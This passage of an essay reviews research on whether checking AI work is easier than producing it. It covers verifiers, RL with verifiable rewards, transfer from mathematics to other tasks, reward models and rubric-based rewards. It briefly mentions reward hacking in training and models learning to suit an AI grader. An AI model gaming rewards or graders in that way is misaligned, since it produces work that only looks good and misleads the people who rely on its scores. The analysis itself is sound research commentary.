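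Without a check, the model would have 60 answers, about three of them right, and no way to tell which. It could pick the most common answer, but that fails if many attempts contain the same mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) cites experiments on mathematics and programming problems in which the share of problems with at least one right attempt exceeded the accuracy of majority voting, and the gap grew as models made more attempts.

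Checks help even more on jobs with many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$) if any uncorrected error ruins the job. If the model can check each step and try it up to three times, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens about once in 8,000 steps, so the whole job succeeds 99.8% of the time. The retries add only about one step's worth of work on average. Checking only at the end of the job helps much less. With up to three attempts at the whole job, the model succeeds 74% of the time and does about twice as much work.

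The table shows what happens when the assumptions fail. In every row, the model gets 95% of steps right at the first try.

| Conditions | Correct steps, after up to three tries | Success on a 20-step job | Longest job with at least 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 36% | 13 steps |
| Perfect check, independent errors | 99.99% | 99.8% | About 5,500 steps |
| Check misses half of the faulty steps | 97.4% | 59% | 26 steps |
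| Perfect check, but the model can never do 1 step in 100 | 99.0% | 82% | 68 steps |

The last column shows why an agent can finish much longer tasks when it checks its work. Uncorrected errors accumulate until one ruins the job, but if the agent corrects its errors as it goes, only those that survive every retry accumulate. Agents have finished some large software projects by running tests after each change, and proof checkers help in a similar way in mathematics.

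But the gain from about 13 steps to 5,500 depends almost entirely on the assumptions. If one step in a hundred is beyond the model's ability, retrying that step doesn't help, and the limit drops to 68 steps. The benefit of making 60 attempts also depends on the assumptions. A 5% success rate could mean that the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, in which case 60 attempts are no better than one.

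A weak check does similar damage. If only 5% of a model's attempts are right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right only 51% of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't change this. The same mistake can also affect both the work and the check. A model that misunderstands what a customer wants may write the wrong program and then write tests that the program passes.

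Some work also can't be checked until it is complete. Majumdar argues that the correctness of a line of code depends mostly on nearby lines, so a program can check syntax and types as the model writes, whereas the right word in a poem may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet. This is plausible but thinly supported. Majumdar measured how strongly tokens depend on one another in five benchmarks, but only over stretches of 32 tokens. The accompanying theorems allow errors to build up exponentially with length in both kinds of writing, so they don't prove that code accumulates fewer errors. And even in code, a bad design decision early in a large program can go unnoticed until the end.

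### When checking is easier than solving

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking is easier than solving. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, such as a completed sudoku grid, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP also contains problems outside P, whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokes that this question is itself an example, because it is extremely hard to solve but people could recognise a solution if they saw one.

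If there are only finitely many possible answers, anyone who can check answers can also find the right one by checking them all, so finding and checking differ only in how much work they take. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of this for software. When only finitely many statements about a program are possible, finding the true ones and checking proposed ones are equivalent problems.

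The analogy is a limited guide to AI. P and NP describe how effort grows with problem size on the hardest cases, while a real task has one size and may be an easy case. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a puzzle has none. A huge number of possible answers also doesn't make a problem hard by itself, because, as the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* points out, a fast algorithm need not search through them at all. The most important limit is that NP by definition contains only problems with a fast check, so it can't be used to estimate how common such problems are.

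### The halting argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes this last point with a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Writing a program that halts (eventually stops running) is trivial, but no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 by showing that such a procedure would lead to a contradiction, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains. If the procedure existed, a program could run it on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

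Several commenters replied that this compares an easy case of writing with the hardest case of checking. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject programs until they get one that obviously halts, such as one with no loops or recursion. They can also ask the writer for a proof, which can make checking much easier. Another commenter gave the example that multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a number is the product of two primes is very hard unless whoever made the number also supplies the primes.

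In the discussion that followed, a participant attributed the difficulty to adversaries and to claims about every possible input. It is easier to write secure software than to verify that someone else's software is secure, because an attacker needs only one hole and the checker has to rule out all of them. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) gives a formal example. Verifying that a program correctly translates one kind of problem into another requires showing that it works on every input, which adds to the difficulty of the problems themselves. A test suite avoids this by trying only some inputs. Software is therefore very easy to check against tests but much harder to check for security.

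The optimists' best answer is that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people miss many bugs in a large code base, but can judge much more easily whether a possible bug is real if a second model points to it. Critics in the LessWrong thread objected that fixing reported bugs never proves that none are left.

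I think the replies work well for a model that makes honest mistakes, since its user can insist on work that is easy to check. They work less well for training, where reward hacking can create adversarial pressure without anyone intending it.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, believes verification is generally easy, not just easier than generation. The verifiability thesis also depends on this stronger claim. Testing a diet may be easier than discovering a good one, but if the test takes years, it is too slow for training or retrying.

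### Whether there is a right answer to check

Majumdar takes a different approach and asks how far the input determines the right output. Let $H(Y)$ be the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ the amount of that uncertainty that the prompt removes, both in bits. The *reliability ceiling* is the share removed:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

For example, suppose the right output is equally likely to be any of 16 options, which is 4 bits of uncertainty, and the prompt narrows them to four, which leaves 2 bits. The ceiling is 0.5. If a missing document would supply one of the remaining bits, giving it to the model raises the ceiling to 0.75. If the last bit depends on the reader's taste, no document can supply it. Majumdar divides tasks accordingly:

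- Fully verifiable: the input fixes the output, as in arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification.
- Ideally verifiable: the output is fixed, but only given information that the input lacks, as in medical diagnosis before all the tests are done.
- Unverifiable: no information would fix the output, because it depends on subjective judgement, as in creative writing.

This usefully distinguishes two reasons for failing at a task. Retrieving documents or asking questions can help with missing information but can't settle a matter of taste. Majumdar finds some support for the distinction in benchmark scores. Top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near 100%. But writing scores might also level off because graders rarely give full marks.

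Majumdar also uses "verifiable" differently from the verifiability thesis, to mean that a right answer exists, whether or not anyone can check it easily. A diagnosis, for example, can have a definite answer that only an autopsy reveals. Majumdar concedes that a fully verifiable task may be computationally intractable. The paper compares fully verifiable tasks to P and ideally verifiable ones to NP, with the missing information as the certificate, but Majumdar says this is not a formal equivalence. Large sudokus show why, since the input fixes the answer but finding it can still be very hard.

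Majumdar also claims that the framework explains the jagged frontier, but it can't explain all of it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on visual puzzles with fixed answers. Majumdar proves that no checker can be perfect on a task whose right answer depends on taste. Training can still work with an imperfect checker that favours good attempts, and readers agree about bad prose often enough to make that possible.

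### The gap between generating and verifying

When no outside check is available, a model may still be able to judge its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement in average quality from filtering or reweighting a model's answers by its own judgement. If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 46% of those it approves are right, the gap is 6 percentage points. Training on the approved answers can then improve the model if its answers vary in quality, its judgement tends to favour the better ones, and training reproduces the quality of the approved answers.

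Song and colleagues tested this on models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, drawing 128 answers to each question. With most methods of checking, the smallest models had almost no gap on school mathematics. With some methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either.

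The sudoku results show that the complexity analogy is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. The puzzles had only four rows and four columns, and checking a completed grid is simple. Yet Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own solutions, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved from 8.8% to 25.8% correct. An easy check helps only if the model can carry it out or a program does it instead.

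In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify the trivia result. They trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. For most models, this gap closed with more training. The gap may be absent from ordinary trivia partly because Song and colleagues had models judge their own guesses, and a model is likely to accept its own wrong guess. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers themselves. They also found that this kind of checking can fail after a fact changes. Models retrained on the changed fact gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct.

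Self-improvement also stops after a while. In the mathematics experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find a right answer in a large number of attempts, probably because they could not recognise rare correct answers.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the levelling-off with a simple curve. If $G_0$ is the gap at the start and $G_\infty$ the gap that remains at the end, then after $t$ rounds

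$$G(t) \approx G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-ct}$$

where $c$ sets how quickly the gap closes. The model improves only while the gap is closing, and a larger starting gap leads to a better final model. Judgements from a stronger outside model raise the limit, and it makes little difference when in training they arrive. The curve fits the experiments well, but Sun and colleagues measure ability mainly by how uncertain a model is about its answers, and a model can be confidently wrong.

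The gap may also explain why RL works on tasks with no answer key. Developers can train a model directly on people's preferences, or first train a reward model on them and then use it for RL. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, yet the two-stage method usually works better. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) propose that a model that judges answers well is simpler than one that writes good answers, so it can be learned from fewer examples. RL then has to search only for models whose answers score well with a simple reward model.

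They tested this on summaries by removing the gap in two ways. First, they cut the summaries to two words, which made writing one about as simple as judging one. The two-stage method's advantage in head-to-head comparisons fell from 10–12 percentage points for full summaries to about 1 point. Second, they scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference text, and the advantage disappeared. A judge would have to know the reference to predict this score, and a model that knew the reference could copy it. Both tests used relatively small models and one kind of writing, and GPT-4o stood in for human judges in the two-word test. But summarising has no answer key, so these results suggest that checking can also help with hard-to-verify tasks where good judgement is easier to learn than good work.

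## Training experiments: does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

If practice on checkable tasks improved a model equally at everything else, checkability would determine how laboratories train AI but not which tasks AI ends up doing well. The verifiability thesis predicts a lasting gap between checkable and other tasks only if improvement transfers weakly. Researchers can measure transfer by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. How to interpret the results depends on what RL does to a model, which researchers dispute.

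### Does RL add abilities or sharpen old ones?

RL gives a model no useful signal from a problem it never solves, so it may only make models reliable at what they could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. It measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

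Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the original averages 11%. With nine attempts, the original is slightly ahead. With 256, it nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model stays at 50%.

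To estimate pass@k, researchers collect $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random $k$ of them would include at least one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one attempt in four is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Yue and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual problems, before and after RL. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

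| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 training steps, with almost no loss of coverage. Further training helped little on new problems and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results. On the 2024 AIME, one original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

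Lucky guesses could inflate these figures, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school problems, the original model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly. They also found that a model trained to imitate worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its own original model at every number of attempts. The limit therefore applied to RL as they tested it, not to all further training.

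### Replies to the sharpening view

Some trained models, however, stay ahead of their originals even with many attempts. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 92,000 checkable examples from six domains. On the AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its original at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On logic-grid puzzles, which are probably rarer than mathematics in pretraining data, both models solved more than their originals even with many attempts.

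Longer training may matter too. Cheng and colleagues cite the 2025 ProRL experiments, in which prolonged RL produced strategies that the original model did not find even with extensive sampling, particularly in domains where that model had performed poorly. The longest run in the table above was 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. But coverage fell during those 450 steps, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can also take a model beyond its original limits.

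Another way to settle the matter is to test sharpening by itself. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained small models on mathematics, rewarding either correct answers or answers to which the original model assigned a high probability. The second reward makes a model more likely to give answers it already favored, without indicating which answers are correct.

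Qwen2.5-3B began at 58.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The reward for correctness raised its accuracy to 66.9%. The reward for probability raised it to a peak of 63.5%, but accuracy then fell to 19.6% because shorter answers are more probable and the model's answers kept shrinking. Searching for the original model's most probable answer, without any training, scored 69.2%, higher than either reward achieved. On harder competitions, however, this search did worse than ordinary sampling from a 4-billion-parameter model, and the reward for correctness gave the best results, including when the model had several attempts.

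On hard problems, then, the check provides information that the model's confidence does not. Mittal and colleagues did not show that training produced solutions the original model could never have reached, so their result is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues found.

The dispute matters less for the verifiability thesis than it seems to. A model with 95% accuracy per step finishes the 20-step job from the previous section 36% of the time. At 5% per step, it would succeed about once in $10^{26}$ attempts. RL that raised per-step accuracy from 5% to 95% would only have sharpened an ability the model already had, but it would have brought the whole job within reach. Tests on short problems with 256 attempts would miss this gain.

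### From mathematics to other checkable tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. They trained one with RL, rewarding correct final answers, and the other to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, filtered to keep those with correct answers. The table gives average scores on three groups of four benchmarks each.

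| Benchmarks | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversational questions, instructions, common sense and detecting false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL in the second row, but the four RL scores average 51.0.) Both methods helped with other reasoning tasks, but imitation badly damaged performance on the last group, while RL improved it. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's word choices and internal representations much less than imitation did, probably because RL selects among the model's own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to write like another model. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a 4-billion-parameter model, where gains on other mathematics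 benchmarks came from the RL stage and not from imitation.

These averages probably overstate the transfer. The planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, accounts for two-thirds of RL's gain in the second row. Some of that jump may have come from a raw pretrained model learning to answer in the expected form. On instruction-following, where the original model was already competent, the score rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. Huan and colleagues also scored all 12 benchmarks by accuracy, so the experiment doesn't directly measure transfer to hard-to-verify tasks.

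Transfer is also uneven among checkable tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained separate models on 3,000 examples from each of their six domains and tested every model on all of them. The models improved at mathematics, code and science whichever domain they were trained on. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables only when trained on that same kind of task. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL can bring out what the model already knows. Even in those subjects, training on other domains raised scores more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones.

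Training on harder problems can reduce transfer to other domains. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems in the training data, the model scored 21.7% instead of 15.8% on AIME, but 73.1% instead of 82.3% on a basic programming test. Training on all six domains together worked about as well as training on a single domain, and sometimes better.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) estimates guaranteed minimum accuracy rather than measuring average scores, and finds a similar asymmetry among four checkable domains. Training on mathematics helped in the other three, but training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the estimate for mathematics.

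### Agents that practise in one environment

Transfer is even weaker for agents, which have to learn how a particular environment works as well as how to reason. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments and tested them in all five: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a simple grid world.

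The models improved by 15 to 79 percentage points in the environment where they had practised. In the other four, the average change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Practice in the household raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score there from 13% to 92%, but added only about 5 points elsewhere. Practice in the grid world lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the shop from 29% to 10%.

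Skills carried over well within an environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. This suggests that changes in the available actions, observations and background knowledge hindered transfer between environments more than difficulty did, which is how Xi and colleagues explain it. Training across several environments gave better overall results. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found that RL in one domain often lowers an agent's performance in unseen ones.

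All five environments have automatic scores, so transfer can be weak even between checkable tasks. This can make AI uneven among checkable tasks as well, depending on which ones developers choose for practice.

### From checkable tasks to conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of transfer across that boundary. Earlier comparisons had changed both the training questions and the source of the reward, so nobody could tell which made the difference. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, training Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts at a time with the same RL algorithm.

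The last two columns below show how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference model's answer on two sets of open-ended requests.

| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 | Programming | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
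| Questions in many subjects | Answer-checking model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions in many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Practice on mathematics improved conversation 45% as much as chat practice did on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. Chat practice improved mathematics and programming about as much as practice on mathematics did, even though the model never saw a correct answer. An answer key helped most on the hardest problems. On recent AIME exams, the model trained with an answer key scored 14.3%, compared with 11.7% after chat practice.

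This is a problem for a simple version of the verifiability thesis, because a learned reward with no answer key produced most of the gain on checkable tasks. Yin and colleagues found that better formatting doesn't explain the improvement on MATH500, since formatting errors were rare even before training. The improvement came from fewer reasoning errors. They also got the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model. But these were short runs on small models with brief answers, and the best AIME score is far below the 77.9% that R1-Zero reached on AIME 2024. The results show that either reward can produce the first gains, but they don't show that either would produce the later ones.

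The starting point matters for conversation too. A model that wins 4.3% of comparisons barely works as an assistant, so almost any practice at answering questions should help. *DeepSeek-R1* reports results for a much larger model (671 billion parameters) that had already learned to converse from examples. A stage of RL aimed at reasoning raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its AlpacaEval score rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. The final stage of RL, which added preference rewards, raised AlpacaEval from 62.1% to 87.6% and Arena-Hard from 75.6% to 92.3%.

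The two sets of results are consistent if practice on checkable tasks teaches a raw model general habits of answering well, but does little to improve its conversation once it has them. This is only a plausible reading, because DeepSeek did not design its training stages as an experiment on transfer.

### Writing, and the trouble with AI judges

AI judges scored nearly all these tests of conversation, and they may rate the style of reasoning models more highly than people do. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a rare study that used human readers, compares 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written from the same prompt. Seven students of English or psychology chose between the two stories in a pair without knowing which model had written which.

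The readers preferred DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, which has the same pretrained base but less emphasis on reasoning, in 42.9% of votes. They preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o in 60.0% or 62.9% of votes, depending on how long GPT-5 reasoned. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. With 20 pairs in each comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The models also differed in more than their practice on checkable tasks, especially GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

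The AI judges preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, while people gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes overall. The researchers had chosen and prompted the judges to match earlier human ratings. An experiment that relied on these judges would have reported a large improvement in storytelling that the readers did not see.

This weakens other positive results about writing. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trained three small Qwen models on a word-association task that a program can score, and reports gains in story writing, understanding humour and creative problem-solving at every size. The thesis says this kind of transfer should be weak, though the practice task was closer to these skills than mathematics is. But the evaluation used Claude as a judge, and on a separate test of generating unrelated words, the two smaller models' vocabulary became much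 less varied. *R2-Write* (2026) finds that letting reasoning models think before writing improves their scores on two writing benchmarks, but by much less than in mathematics.

There is even less evidence on advice, strategy and long-range planning. The planning benchmark and the agents' environments described above have definite goals and can be scored quickly. None of these experiments tracked the results of a model's advice for long enough to see whether it was good.

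### How large is the spillover?

In an online discussion of AI progress, two participants guessed, without giving calculations, how much practice on checkable tasks helps with tasks that have no verifier. One guessed that tasks without a verifier get less than 10% of the proportional improvement seen on checkable ones. The other guessed that, even when the two tasks are closely related, a model would need three to ten times as many examples of the checkable task to improve as much as it would by practising the other task directly. An example was practising olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs.

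They also measure different things, and both could be right or wrong together. The experiments give a rough idea of each.

The first guess concerns how much a model improves on other tasks relative to the tasks it was trained on. Huan and colleagues calculate almost the same ratio. They divide the average proportional gain on their last group of benchmarks by the gain in mathematics, and get 29%. But most of that comes from a single benchmark of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that benchmark, the figure is about 5%. In the agent experiments of Xi and colleagues, the average gain in other environments was about 7% of the gain in the training environment for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. These numbers are close to the guess, but every task behind them is checkable, so the lack of a verifier cannot explain the weak transfer.

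The second guess is about how different kinds of practice compare for the same target. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score to 34.8%, while 5,000 mathematics prompts raised it to 29.9%. This implies that mathematics prompts were at least five times less efficient, which is within the guessed range. With 5,000 prompts of each kind, though, the gain from mathematics was more than a fifth of the gain from chat, because the first 1,000 chat prompts gave more than half of the improvement that 5,000 did.

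Checkable practice may not substitute for practice on hard-to-verify tasks at a constant rate. Another team had trained a model of the same size on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, 46 times as many as Yin and colleagues used, and it scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. If checkable practice were merely inefficient, that much of it should have produced a higher score. The result looks more like a ceiling, which would fit Ord's view that hard-to-verify tasks follow a lower curve. If so, training on more mathematics and code will not close the gap, and developers will have to reward models directly for the neglected tasks, for instance by having a model grade attempts against written criteria.

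The participant who guessed three to ten times also argued from experience that current models explain papers and propose follow-up experiments far better than models with pretraining alone. Others suggested that models learn general working habits from RL, such as reading the documentation before writing code, keeping usable notes and backtracking after a mistake. This is plausible, but products like Claude have also been fine-tuned on examples and preference feedback, so their skill at explaining doesn't show how much practice on checkable tasks contributed.

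### From small models to frontier systems

With small open models, researchers can change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed, so they can show that a particular reward caused a particular gain. Nobody outside a frontier laboratory can establish this for the laboratory's products. Small models are less useful for predicting how much transfer a frontier system gets.

The choice of model makes these results harder to interpret. Most of the experiments above used the Qwen family, and Cheng and colleagues cite research in which Qwen models improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while other families improved much less. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from abilities that Qwen models acquired in pretraining and that training brings out regardless of the practice task. Results from a raw pretrained model can also exaggerate transfer, as the conversation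 scores suggest.

Other differences could make transfer stronger at the frontier. Larger models may get more from RL, as the AIME results of Cheng and colleagues suggest, and practice in many environments worked better than practice in one. A system trained in thousands of environments might pick up habits that it would not learn from any single one, or it might just have practised something close to whatever task a tester chooses. Claude's progress at Pokémon was cited in the same online discussion as evidence of transfer because, according to Anthropic's public stream of the games, the model never trained on them. Most tasks come with no such statement, and the sceptical participant conceded not knowing which environments the laboratories use, and therefore which tasks to count as untrained.

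## Training experiments: rewards for tasks without an answer key

To reward models directly for hard-to-verify tasks, developers need a verifier that works without an answer key. Building one also tests the verifiability thesis's causal claim that progress speeds up wherever a good verifier exists.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

The oldest such verifier is the reward model. To build one, developers first have people choose between two answers, which is easier than writing an ideal one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it on many such choices.

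This worked well for general helpfulness. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) recounts that a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, trained this way, followed instructions better than a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. In the chat experiments in the previous section, practice with a reward model also gave the largest gains in conversation. But a reward model learns only what people notice when they compare answers, and people often disagree, at rates *CAPE* cites as 30–50% on subtle comparisons.

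### Comparing an answer with an expert's

Some questions have a right answer that a simple program can't recognise because it can be worded in many ways. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected exam questions for *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, and simple rules could check the answers to only 60% of the mathematics problems and 45% of the questions in other subjects.

Su and colleagues used a language model as the verifier. It reads the question, the last line of the attempt and the expert's answer, and judges whether the two answers match. The reward is either its yes-or-no verdict or the probability it gives to "yes". To reduce the computation this takes, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdicts on 160,000 attempts, so no expert had to mark any of them.

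They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each of two collections. The table gives the percentage of test questions each version answered correctly.

| Training | School mathematics | College exams in many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| RL with a rule-based check | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| RL with the small model as verifier | 62.9 | 30.0 |

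The difference grew with more training data. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 questions raised the college score from 30.8% to 35.0% with the model verifier, but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule was fast and completely consistent and took little compute, but it was the worse verifier because it only checked whether the answer contained the reference text, not whether the answer was correct.

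A weakness of the study is that the 72-billion-parameter model also graded the tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to suit that model's grading. However, its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's. *RLPR*, another 2025 method, uses no verifier. Its reward is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reference answer.

Both methods extend RLVR to exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. They need a definite answer to compare with, so they don't help with giving advice or writing a story.

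### Scoring against a rubric

A *rubric reward* replaces the single right answer with a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. A second model, the judge, checks an attempt against them. In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

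$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer puts a full correction at 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dose) but recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The table shows scores for two invented answers. One shows the calculation and recommends all 780 mEq. The other gives no calculation and recommends about 150 mEq because a full correction would be risky.

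| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with calculation | Safe dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
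| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The safe answer scores higher, but most of its lead would disappear if a lenient judge gave full credit for the half-met criterion. The answer that recommends five times the right dose would then score 0.45.

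Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method had the judge read the rubric's criteria and then give one overall rating. In relative terms, this method scored up to 31% higher than the baseline on HealthBench (medical conversations with criteria written by physicians) and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond (a multiple-choice science test).

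A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts, shows where the gain came from. Using a judge's ratings alone gave a score of 23.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer, and 32.0% when it used a rubric written without one. A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer gave 35.9%, so either the reference or the rubric alone provided about two-thirds of the gain. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, no better than the model's best ones, which suggests that experts' time is better spent writing answers than criteria.

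The HealthBench figures from the main experiment probably overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the test. The much smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is more trustworthy.

People also agree more when they judge against specific criteria. Ball had five annotators assess 500 model outputs. They agreed 63% of the time on broad questions, such as whether an output was good medical advice, and 85% of the time on narrower ones, such as whether it recommended only approved drugs and mentioned reasons not to take them. But the narrower questions are easier to agree on partly because they leave out most of what makes advice good.

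### Training a model to criticise its own proofs

A mathematical proof in ordinary language has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a correct conclusion can follow from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that needs no reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal ones. They then trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score, giving a higher reward the closer the prediction came to the experts' score.

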